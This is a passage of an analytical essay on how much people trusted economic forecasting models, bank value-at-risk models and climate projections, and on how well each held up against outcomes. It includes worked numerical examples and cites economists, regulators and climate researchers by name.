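All the figures are percentages. Suppose inflation has varied between 0% and 4% for many years and people have always expected 2%. An economist who studies this period finds a perfect relationship:

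unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × actual inflation

The equation leaves out expectations because they never changed. The economist uses it to predict that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%, and the government adopts that policy.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Economist's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Policy begins | 2% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
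| People adapt | 6% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Government reverses the policy | 6% | 2% | 7% | 5% |

The policy works at first, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation remains higher than before. Holding unemployment at 3% would require 10% inflation, then 14% once people came to expect 10%. If the government goes back to 2% inflation, unemployment rises to 7% until expectations fall.

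A model can forecast well even if it misdescribes how people respond to policy. Before the policy changed, the economist's equation forecast unemployment perfectly, and it would have continued to do so if the government had left policy alone. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, makes the general point that the Lucas critique does not apply to forecasts that assume unchanged policy. A model can also describe people's responses to policy correctly and still forecast badly because oil prices or harvests change unpredictably.

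Add factors, the manual adjustments forecasters make to a model's output, can make its forecasts accurate without fixing the theory behind them. Once people expect 6% inflation, the economist's equation gives an unemployment rate 2 points too low. A forecaster who notices the pattern adds 2 points, and the forecasts become accurate again. But the adjusted equation still implies that another 4 points of inflation would permanently cut unemployment by another 2 points. Lucas readily accepted that forecasters were successful but argued that their success was no evidence for the theory built into their models.

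The critique shows that this kind of error is possible, but economists need data to estimate its size in a real economy. Christ takes the warning seriously but thinks economists need not worry about it when a policy resembles those of the period they studied. An ordinary change in interest rates may alter expectations very little, while a new inflation target could alter them a great deal.

The 1970s seemed to confirm the critique. In 1975 US unemployment averaged 8.5% while consumer prices rose by about 9%, which a stable trade-off between the two could not explain. But changing expectations were not the only cause of the models' large errors after the 1973 oil crisis. Christ points out that most models designed before the crisis had no variables for the price or quantity of oil, an ordinary forecasting fault that contributed to the errors.

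### Did the models fail?

In 1978 Lucas and Thomas Sargent declared that Keynesian macroeconomics had failed because it lacked "a sound theoretical or econometric basis". Their paper applies the words "failed" or "failure" to the models 17 times, by Backhouse and Cherrier's count. Lucas and Sargent objected that the equations did not follow from a consistent account of how people plan for the future, and that modelers had chosen without good reason which variables to leave out of each equation.

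Backhouse and Cherrier reply that the builders knew their models were untidy and had reasons for it. Because theory described economies at rest and the builders had to describe one in constant motion, they used whatever evidence they had and revised the equations as new data arrived. They also did not ignore expectations, and by 1974 members of the group had published work on the role of expected inflation in interest rates and investment. Arnold Kling, an economist who once worked at the Fed, wrote that most customers of the forecasting firms valued the judgement in the add factors more than the models.

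This reply answers the charge that customers had been fooled, because a company that knowingly pays for an economist's judgement, presented in a consistent set of figures, has not overtrusted the equations. It does not answer Lucas's point that the forecasters' success was due to the forecasters rather than their equations. Customers could be right to buy the forecasts even if a government would be wrong to use the same equations to choose an inflation rate.

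People are therefore more likely to have trusted the models too much for policy advice than for forecasting, but the evidence is indirect. Diebold writes that academics and governments routinely used the models for policy analysis in the 1960s. But two successive Fed chairmen distrusted them, and it is unclear how much the Fed-MIT-Penn model influenced any decision. Inflation might have risen just as much in the 1970s without the models.

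### Universities and central banks

Academic economists abandoned the models within about a decade, and many turned to methods with very little theory. In 1980 Christopher Sims proposed the vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the past values of every variable in the system. A version with three variables might use the last four quarters of inflation, unemployment and interest rates to predict each of the three. Sims thought many of the assumptions in the large models were arbitrary, especially the treatment of some variables as outside influences on the economy. A government's budget, for example, affects the economy but also depends on it.

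A vector autoregression that uses the past four quarters of six variables needs 24 coefficients in each equation, plus a constant. With 100 variables it would need 400, far more than the 160 observations in 40 years of quarterly data. Christ also complains that the method makes almost no use of what economists know about their subject. In McNees's studies, a version that limits the coefficients statistically was slightly more accurate than the large models for real GNP and slightly less accurate for most other variables.

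The Fed was still using the large Fed-MIT-Penn model in 1995, having expanded it from about 65 or 70 behavioural equations to 124 by 1985. The model's successor, FRB/US, is also large, and its equations rely heavily on past data. Diebold writes that reports of the death of the large forecasting models "are not exaggerated", but he acknowledges that the Fed and the International Monetary Fund were still using models in this tradition in 1997.

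FRB/US addresses Lucas's critique by letting users choose how households, firms and investors form expectations. Users can assume that people extrapolate from past patterns in the economy, or that they understand the new policy and foresee its effects. In the earlier example, higher inflation would cut unemployment for a time under the first assumption, but unemployment would stay at 5% throughout under the second. Running the model both ways shows how much the advice depends on an assumption that nobody can check in advance.

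Universities and central banks reacted differently partly because a professor could reject a model for its poor theoretical foundation and work on something else, while the Fed's staff still had to estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect housing, cars and employment. Small models with better theory had no equations for most of these. Without its large model, the Fed would have fallen back on informal judgement, which did worse than adjusted models in most of the comparisons from the 1960s. Academics may well have been right to reject the models as theory, but the evidence did not show that the models were useless for forecasting.

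### A second generation of models and a second backlash

Academics eventually built replacements to meet the Lucas critique. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model starts from what people want and what firms can produce. Households decide how much to spend and save over time, firms set prices and hire workers, and the central bank follows a rule for interest rates. The model traces how everyone responds to random shocks, such as a sudden change in productivity. People in the standard versions have rational expectations, meaning they know how the model economy works and make no systematic mistakes about it. When the central bank changes its rule, their expectations change too.

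By the mid-2000s several central banks had adopted DSGE models. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters built a well-known version that explained seven US data series, and they reported that it forecast about as well as vector autoregressions. Central banks generally added such models to the ones they already had. Backhouse and Cherrier describe the Fed as treating Lucas's kind of modelling as one more tool, so officials never relied entirely on DSGE models.

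Then bank losses on mortgage investments led to a deep recession in 2008 and 2009. The standard DSGE models of the time had almost no role for banks or defaults. At a congressional hearing in 2010, the Nobel laureate Robert Solow said these models did not "pass the smell test". He argued that they treated a whole economy as if it were one consistent person following a rational long-term plan, and so left out the conflicts of interest and mistaken expectations that matter in a crisis.

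In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), Paul Romer, who later also won a Nobel Prize, argued that the models relied on imaginary shocks to explain booms and slumps, and that their results depended on assumptions economists had put in without evidence. Lucas and Sargent had made much the same complaint about Keynesian models, and Romer thought the models that replaced them had made the problem worse.

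Hendry (2020) goes further in *A Short History of Macro-econometric Modelling*, writing that DSGE models should have ended with their forecast failures in the recession. But Hendry's own explanation of those failures applies to almost all econometric models. Most assume that the economy tends to return to a normal level, and they go wrong when that level suddenly shifts. Suppose unemployment has averaged 5%, jumps to 9% and stays there. A model in which half the gap closes each quarter will keep forecasting 7%, which is 2 points too low. A "no change" forecast will be wrong only in the quarter of the jump. Adding 2 points to the model's forecast (an add factor) would also correct it, which helps explain why simple rules and fudged models both do well after a shock.

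If other methods also missed the recession, then missing it is weak evidence against DSGE models in particular. Solow's and Romer's criticisms do not depend on the forecasts and have to be answered separately.

V. V. Chari, an economist who defended the models at the same hearing as Solow, said that newer versions already included different kinds of households and financial markets that worked badly. On this view, DSGE is a way of writing down theories, and the failure of one theory does not discredit the method. This defense has some merit, but it makes the method hard to test, because modelers can always add whatever the last crisis showed to be missing.

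In a 2015 reply, Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide backtested a DSGE model that included the cost of borrowing for risky firms and was built from parts economists had published before the crisis. Once the model was given data on the jump in borrowing costs in late 2008, it predicted a deep slump and only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what happened.

Christ had proposed a standard for such tests two decades earlier. A model built before an event deserves more confidence than one built afterwards, even if both fit the data equally well, because anyone who knows the outcome can shape the model to match it. The 2015 model falls between the two. Its parts were older than the crisis, but researchers chose and combined them knowing that the crisis had been financial. It also needed the jump in borrowing costs as an input, so it could not have been used to predict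 the crisis a year ahead.

The second backlash also improved the reputation of the older models. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in 2018 that policy models need only a loose basis in theory, and that early modelers were right to use data to determine the final form of their equations. Simon Wren-Lewis of Oxford argued in the same year that economists would have coped better with the recession if they had kept developing the older models alongside the newer ones. In 2019 economists at the European Central Bank introduced a large model similar to FRB/US.

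DSGE modelling also continued. Many researchers replaced the single representative household with millions of simulated ones that differ in income and wealth, which addresses part of Solow's complaint. Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics, who helped develop these models, now argues that their households are implausibly well informed, since each must track how wealth is distributed across the whole population to forecast prices. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still publishing forecasts from its DSGE model in 2025, with a note that they were not the bank's official forecast.

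The inflation of 2021 and 2022 surprised forecasters who used every kind of model, and the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, to review its methods. Central banks again kept their models. They have mostly used DSGE models, large models like FRB/US, and vector autoregressions side by side, and their staff still adjust the results by hand.

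## Bank risk models: predicted losses compared with actual ones

A bank can check its risk model every trading day, whereas economists may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right. If the model is accurate, losses should exceed its 99% value-at-risk (VaR) on only 1% of days, or two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. A bank whose losses exceed it 20 times in a year almost certainly has a faulty model.

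### Calculating VaR

The most common method, historical simulation, applies past price changes to a bank's present holdings. Suppose a bank takes the price changes from each of the last 20 trading days and works out what each would do to its current portfolio. The portfolio gains money on 11 of those days. On the other nine it loses these amounts, in millions of dollars:

9, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1

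Five percent of 20 days is one day, so the 95% VaR is $5 million, the loss that only one day exceeded. A 99% VaR needs a longer list of days, and banks typically use one to five years of prices.

If the worst loss had been $90 million instead of $9 million, VaR would still be $5 million. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, warns against reading VaR as the worst possible loss, since losses should regularly exceed it even when the model is perfect. VaR also depends on which days are in the list. If all 20 were calm, it will be low even if markets are about to become volatile.

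### The 1996 rules and their backtest

Bankers Trust, a New York bank, developed a forerunner of value at risk (VaR) in the late 1970s. J.P. Morgan popularised the method in 1994 by publishing its own version, RiskMetrics, and regulators soon adopted it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, had already agreed in 1988 that banks should hold capital (mostly shareholders' money) worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

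In 1996 the Basel Committee extended its capital rules to losses from changes in market prices. Banks could calculate the capital they needed with a standard formula or, if their national regulator approved, with their own value-at-risk (VaR) models. *Basel III C*, a Yale case study (McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick, 2014), explains that the committee did not want its rules to hold back the risk systems that banks were already building. The banks' models typically produced lower capital requirements than the standard formula, which encouraged banks to develop models but also rewarded them for models that underestimated risk.

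Two safeguards limited the danger. Regulators multiplied a bank's 10-day VaR by at least three, so a bank with a VaR of $100 million needed $300 million of capital. They also counted exceedances of the one-day VaR over the previous 250 trading days and raised the multiplier if there were too many. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) divides the results into three zones:

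- Green (up to four exceedances): the multiplier stays at 3.
- Yellow (five to nine): the multiplier normally rises, from 3.4 for five exceedances to 3.85 for nine, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- Red (ten or more): the multiplier rises to 4, and the bank must start improving its model immediately.

The committee published a table of the test's error rates. If a model is correct, each day has a 1% chance of an exceedance, so the chance of none in 250 days is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of four or fewer is 89.2%. The rest of the table repeats this calculation for worse models.

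| True share of days with losses above VaR | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test flags about 11% of correct models and passes about 44% of models whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other. Exceedances are so rare that a year of data can't reliably distinguish a correct model, which averages 2.5 a year, from one that averages five. With 1,000 days of data and a limit of 14 exceedances, the test would flag about 8% of correct models and pass only about 10% of those with twice as many exceedances as expected. But collecting that much data would take four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed both its holdings and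 its model.

Passing a 2% model may not be a serious problem. If daily results follow a bell curve, the correct VaR is only about 14% higher than that model's figure, and the multiplier of three more than covers the gap. But real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve implies, and the committee acknowledged that this could make the gap larger.

The count also leaves out the size and timing of the losses. A bank that had four exceedances in one week, each ten times its VaR, would stay in the green zone. The test assumes that exceedances are independent, although a cluster is a clear sign that a model has failed to keep up with the market. *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009) reports North Carolina State University research which found that regulators' tests do not detect this fault.

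### Exceedances in 2007 and 2008

Trouble in the market for American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) spread to bank trading desks in the summer of 2007. The third-quarter counts below come from *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in the trade magazine Risk.

| Bank | Period | VaR level | Exceedances | Expected from a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 2007 | 99% | 29 | 2–3 |
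| UBS | 2008 | 99% | 50 | 2–3 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2007 | 99% | 12 | 2–3 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2008 | 99% | 35 | 2–3 |
| Credit Suisse | Third quarter of 2007 | 99% | 7 | under 1 |
| Bear Stearns | Third quarter of 2007 | 95% | 10 | about 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Third quarter of 2007 | 95% | 5 | about 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | Third quarter of 2007 | 95% | 3 | about 3 |

The Swiss bank UBS had no exceedances from 1998 until that quarter, when it had 16. Jorion concludes that UBS's risk system was flawed, since bad luck alone could not plausibly explain its 29 exceedances in 2007. Lehman Brothers had about as many exceedances as a correct model should produce, yet it went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in Risk, concludes that exceedances cannot predict which banks will fail. A bank can fail because its lenders refuse to renew their loans, a risk that a measure of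 daily trading losses does not cover.

The size of the losses was more damaging than their number. UBS lost about 13.7 billion Swiss francs on subprime positions in the fourth quarter of 2007, according to Investment Executive. UBS's *Registration Document* lists the bank's highest 10-day VaR that year as 814 million francs. If UBS had lost that amount in every ten-day stretch of the quarter, the total would have been about 5 billion francs.

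UBS blamed extreme market movements and the failure of its hedges (investments meant to offset losses elsewhere). It also acknowledged that its model, which drew on five years of past prices, was slow to react when markets became more volatile. From January 2008 the bank excluded its subprime and related mortgage positions from VaR and controlled them separately, so its 50 exceedances that year came from the rest of its trading.

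Risk models that rely on long price histories can be slow to register a rise in volatility. Suppose the typical daily movement of a portfolio suddenly doubles from 1% to 2%. After 25 days, a model that gives equal weight to the last 250 days estimates the movement at only 1.14%, because 225 of those days were calm. Losses then exceed the model's 99% VaR on about 9% of days. If the model instead gives each day 6% less weight than the following day, its estimate reaches 1.83% in the same 25 days, and losses exceed its VaR on fewer than 2% of days. Jorion shows the same lag in the American stock market, where a one-year average of volatility fell below a faster-moving estimate starting in the middle of 2007.

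The best evidence on accuracy comes from confidential records that five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the banks' daily value at risk (VaR) with their trading results from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' VaR was too high, at roughly twice the loss that trading results exceeded on 1% of days. One reason is that the results included fees, which offset some trading losses. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR too often at all five banks, and the days when this happened came in clusters. Over the whole period, losses exceeded VaR about as often as they should have at four of the five banks. A model could therefore look accurate on average even though it overstated risk in calm markets and understated it in the crisis.

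O'Brien and Szerszen also built a simple benchmark from each bank's past trading results, without data on what the bank owned. The method, GARCH, estimates tomorrow's volatility from a long-run average, the previous estimate and the size of the latest gain or loss. The benchmark was more accurate than the banks' own VaR in both periods, and its exceedances did not cluster in the crisis, though there were still too many. In *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, Tran and Tran found that similar formulas easily outperformed the internal models of seven large international banks.

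If the purpose was to set a limit on daily losses, anyone who relied on a bank's VaR instead of such a formula trusted the bank's model too much. But the banks' models could also show where the danger lay, for example in Japanese bonds or American mortgages, which a formula based on total profits cannot do. The banks' VaR figures also predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss better than the GARCH benchmark did, partly because GARCH overreacted to single bad days.

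Widespread use of VaR could also make markets more dangerous. Adrian (2018) explains in *Risk Management and Regulation* that a firm with a VaR limit has to sell when volatility rises. If many firms sell together, prices fall further and past data become a worse guide to risk, much as the Lucas critique would suggest. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaR figures rose together in the crisis, but they attribute this mainly to slow updating rather than a simultaneous reaction to the market.

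### Mortgage securities and the Gaussian copula

A different model helped to create the securities on which UBS lost so much. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after losses have used up all the tranches below it. The safety of the top tranche therefore depends on the chance that many borrowers will default at the same time.

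David Li, then at J.P. Morgan, published an influential way to calculate this in 2000. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, and Li used a version based on the bell curve, known as the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, each loan gets a hidden score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M stands for the state of the economy, which is the same for every loan, and Z for the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, which is −1.645 for a loan with a 5% chance of default. The correlation, ρ, determines how strongly the loans' scores rise and fall together.

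The table shows this formula's results for a very large pool of loans, each with a 5% chance of default. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, yet the top tranche is almost 400 times as likely to lose money at a correlation of 0.30 as at 0.05. Someone who estimates the default rate perfectly can still be badly wrong about the tranche's risk. Using the bell curve also means assuming that the link between loans weakens the further the scores fall. A nationwide fall in house prices is likely to strengthen it.

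Jorion writes that the agencies that rated these securities estimated correlations from a period of rising house prices, when few borrowers defaulted together. Their estimates were too low, so they gave AAA, their top rating, to tranches that should have been rated lower. UBS then treated AAA tranches in its VaR model as if they were AAA corporate bonds. Better VaR equations would not have removed the agencies' error, because it was in the ratings that UBS used as an input.

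People disagree about whether anyone on Wall Street believed the formula. In a 2009 Wired article, the journalist Felix Salmon wrote that the industry adopted Li's method because it was simple and then ignored warnings about its limits. Adrian also writes that risk managers and rating agencies embraced it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, who interviewed market participants, describe bank modellers who knew the formula's faults but kept using it because everyone else did, which made it easier to agree on prices and to record profit on a deal as soon as it was signed.

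Both accounts can be right, because they describe different people. A trader whose bonus depended on that year's profit could use the formula without believing it. An investor who bought a tranche for its AAA rating was also relying on the formula, without ever seeing it. The trader's doubts did little to reduce the bank's reliance on the formula if the bank still used its results to price the securities and decide to keep them. But those doubts matter when choosing a remedy, because teaching traders about the formula's limits would not have changed what they were paid to do. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* reports that the bank later admitted to failures in its pay systems as well as its risk controls.

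### New limits on models

Bankers' confidence in models fell quickly. *A return to nuts and bolts* (Wood, Risk, 2008) quotes a senior risk manager at a British bank who recalled lobbying for rules based on internal models and said that bankers had been "completely mad". UBS reported relying less on VaR and more on stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis.

Others thought banks had trusted their models too little. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, told Wood that models had shown a need for much more capital in late 2005 and early 2006, when banks could have raised it cheaply, but "people just didn't trust the models". This is one insider's recollection, but it shows that a bank could ignore a model that indicated a need for more capital and still use its results to justify a low capital requirement.

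Regulators' first package of changes, known as Basel 2.5, took effect at the end of 2011 in many countries. It added stressed VaR, which a bank calculates by running its model on 12 months of data from a period of severe losses, so a calm year can no longer drive the whole capital requirement down. It also added a capital charge for defaults and credit downgrades, and barred banks from using their models for most securities made from pooled loans.

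The next reform replaced VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. In the 20-day example, the average loss on the worst two days is $7 million. If the worst loss were $90 million instead of $9 million, the average would rise to $47.5 million, while VaR would stay at $5 million. But an average of rare losses is hard to estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated expected shortfall from the banks' trading results and found that it understated the average size of the worst losses in the crisis. Under the new rules, the multiplier still depends on how often losses exceed a 99% VaR.

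Two other limits apply to more than trading. The output floor prevents a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure that standard formulas give. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk weights.

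These reforms were still incomplete in 2026. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025, set it at 55% for 2026 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. It postponed its new trading rules, including expected shortfall, until 2027. Britain plans to introduce most of its package in 2027 and the part that covers internal trading models in 2028. American regulators proposed their version in 2023, then began redrafting it after strong opposition from banks. They also loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks in 2026. The original backtest can still lead to a capital penalty. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* describes a quarter in which the bank lost a combined $188 million on two days when its losses exceeded its VaR.

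### Did regulators go too far?

The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, argued that internal models could not have caused the crisis because most banks began using them only in 2008. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, pointed out that this argument concerns models of credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay. The banks' group also said that average risk weights rose after banks adopted these models, and took this as a sign of greater caution. The think tank replied that an average can hide large differences between banks, and that a rise does not show whether the new level is high enough.

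The argument about dates is a fair defence of credit models, but not of VaR. Banks could use VaR to set capital for trading from 1998, when the 1996 rules took effect, and much of UBS's loss came from trading positions. The charge of overcorrection is therefore stronger against the output floor, which also restricts credit models, than against stressed VaR, which addresses a fault evident in the exceedance counts.

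Another reason for regulators to limit models was that different banks' models gave very different results for the same portfolio. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 17 banks to calculate capital for the same 42 imaginary portfolios. For one of the two most diversified portfolios, the answers ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, according to McNamara and colleagues. Some of the spread came from legitimate choices, such as how many years of data to use, and the exercise did not show that banks had manipulated their results. The committee considered some variety desirable, because banks that all used the same model might all make the same mistake. But investors can learn little from a bank's capital ratio if another approved model would have tripled the requirement. A similar exercise with 35 European banks found significant differences in their credit models too, so the case for a floor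 does not rest only on what happened in 2007 and 2008.

An editorial in Risk, *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management*, argues that restrictions on capital models will make banks less careful. If regulators encourage banks to model their risks but won't let the results affect capital requirements, banks may ask "Why bother?" The leverage ratio also requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank bound by the ratio has a reason to choose the loan, which usually earns more. Both predictions about incentives are plausible, but the editorial offers no data on whether banks cut back their modelling.

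Regulators had lost more trust in recent prices as a guide to the future than in the VaR method itself. *The VAR-centric models that never were*, an analysis of 59 European and American banks in Risk, finds that VaR made up a median of 19.9% of their modelled market-risk requirements at the end of 2024. The median share never exceeded 31.6%, even after the market panic of early 2020. However, stressed VaR, which is the same kind of calculation with harsher data, rarely accounted for less than half. At some banks, more than half of the requirement came from charges for risks that the models did not capture. At JP Morgan, the share was 61.9%.

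In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended their comparison to the years after the crisis and found that the banks' VaR figures were again too high. This alone doesn't show that the banks overcorrected, because the same banks had overstated VaR before the crisis, and a model based on a long period of past data still includes crisis days after markets calm down.

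The replacements for banks' own risk models are harder to test, so it is difficult to tell whether they are more accurate. A bank can check a value-at-risk (VaR) prediction the next day. A standard formula or a leverage ratio produces an amount of capital with no stated chance that losses will exceed it, so nobody can check whether losses exceed it more often than they should. Some banks' own estimates were also hard to test. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of capital to cover a year's losses with 99.98% confidence. Losses should exceed such a figure about once in 5,000 years, and Jorion thought the estimate could be wrong by several billion euros.

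## Climate models: projections compared with observed warming

Climate projections take decades to test, but the oldest computer projections of global warming date from around 1970.

### How a climate model produces a projection

A modern climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid of boxes. At each time step, a computer calculates how much sunlight each box absorbs, how much heat it gives off, and how much air, water and heat move into neighbouring boxes. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and adjust some of the constants until the results resemble the real climate. The earliest projections came from much simpler models that calculated the balance of incoming and outgoing energy for the planet as a whole.

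To make a projection, modellers combine a climate model's physical equations with a scenario, which is a set of assumptions about future emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. Emissions depend on populations, economies and policies, which modellers can't predict from physics.

Emissions change the composition of the air, which changes the radiative forcing, the extra energy the planet gains per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. A rough formula then gives the warming:

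warming = response × increase in forcing ÷ 3.7

"Response" here means the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise. It is smaller than climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. The table compares two hypothetical models with a hypothetical real world.

| | Response (°C) | Increase in forcing (watts per m²) | Warming (°C) |
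|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Model A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.71 |

Judging climate models only by their projected temperatures can lead someone to trust the wrong one. Suppose model A has the right physics, but its projection is a third too warm because its scenario contains too much forcing. Model B responds too strongly to forcing, but its projection is close to the observed temperature because its scenario contains too little.

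### A test of 17 old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined models published between 1970 and 2007, including several from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. The main comparison covers 17 projections, the latest from 2001. It excludes the 2007 projection, which had only ten years of data to check. The paper compares each projection only with temperatures measured after its publication, so the modellers could not have fitted their models to those temperatures. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the gap between them was within the 95% margin of uncertainty.

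Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm, and three were too cool. The researchers then adjusted for errors in the scenarios without re-running the old models with the true emissions. They divided each model's warming by its increase in forcing from human causes, multiplied the result by 3.7 to get the model's implied response, and compared that with the same calculation for the real world. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

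The best-known case is the model that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. Under Hansen's middle scenario, which he called the most plausible, the model projected about 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Adjusted for that difference (1.54 / 1.27), the model's warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

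Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of how researchers use climate scenarios, was not persuaded. In a comment on Gavin Schmidt's 2019 blog post about the results, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, he wrote that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Pielke and the researchers were judging different uses of the model. A city that planned for the temperatures in Hansen's middle scenario would have prepared for too much warming, whatever the cause of the error, but a physicist testing whether the equations work has to allow for the scenario's incorrect emissions.

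Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection against a benchmark that assumes no warming. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does worse than the benchmark scores below 0.

| Projection | Score for temperature | Score after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
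| Hansen, 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average score is the same in both columns, but the adjustment raised the scores of models that had been given the wrong emissions and lowered the scores of models that had been right partly by luck. Mitchell's model resembles Model B above. Several 1970s models ignored the oceans' slow warming, which made their response too strong, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak.

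The rise from ten consistent projections to 14 therefore doesn't mean that the adjustment reduced the typical error. The adjusted test is also easier to pass because of uncertainty about how much sunlight aerosols (fine airborne particles) have reflected. After the adjustment, the score for Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94, and the projection still counts as consistent.

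"No change" is an easy benchmark to beat when temperatures keep rising, as it was for forecasts of a growing economy. Extending the recent trend would be a harder benchmark. In the early 1970s, it would have wrongly predicted cooling, because scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s it would have predicted warming, but Hausfather and colleagues did not test the later projections against it. The early projections are therefore more impressive, even though they came from cruder models.

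The adjustment assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. This fails when forcing levels off, because temperatures keep rising while the oceans respond to earlier forcing. Forcing in Hansen's low scenario was roughly constant after 2000, so its poor adjusted score is little evidence about the model's physics. Schmidt, one of the researchers, also directs the NASA institute where Hansen built the model, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

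The test covers only the average temperature of the Earth's surface. In 2021 the IPCC reported that the newest models still had errors in rainfall patterns, especially over tropical oceans, and that most models overestimated warming in the tropical upper atmosphere by about 0.1°C per decade. It had low confidence in simulations of how ice sheets might become unstable. A model's record on global temperature gives little reassurance to a town that sizes its storm drains using the model's local rainfall projections.

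### The slower warming after 1998

Between 1998 and 2012 the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than in previous decades. Climate sceptics cited this "hiatus" for years as evidence that the planet wasn't warming much, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Warming ‘Hiatus’ Is Debunked Again by Researchers*. *IPCC’s pause ‘logic’*, a 2013 blog post by the climate scientist Judith Curry, quoted a draft IPCC report's finding that 111 of 114 model runs had warmed faster than the real world over those 15 years. The runs warmed by an average of 0.21°C per decade, compared with about 0.04°C in the temperature record the IPCC used.

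Fifteen years is a short period for measuring a trend, and this one began with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. Suppose the planet warms by exactly 0.2°C per decade, except that the first year is 0.2°C too hot. A straight line fitted to the first 15 years would rise by only 0.15°C per decade, while one fitted to the first 40 years would rise by 0.19°C per decade.

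One hot year can't explain the whole gap. The IPCC's *Evaluation of Climate Models*, a chapter of its 2013 report, attributed about half of the slowdown to natural variation within the climate system and the rest to weaker forcing, from a dip in the sun's output and a series of small volcanic eruptions. Most of the model runs had not started from the actual state of the oceans, so their El Niños came in different years from the real ones. Such runs can't be expected to match a particular 15-year period, but the fact that 111 of the 114 failed to still needed explaining.

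Some of the models were also too sensitive to greenhouse gases. The IPCC concluded that near-term warming projections should be scaled down by about 10%, though this was too little to explain the gap. Later research found faults in how projections had been compared with observations. Stolpe and colleagues list several, including sparse measurements in the fastest-warming regions, changes in the instruments that measured sea temperatures, and the assumption that seawater warms as fast as the air above it. *Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'* (Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had also reached conflicting conclusions because they defined "hiatus" differently and used different datasets.

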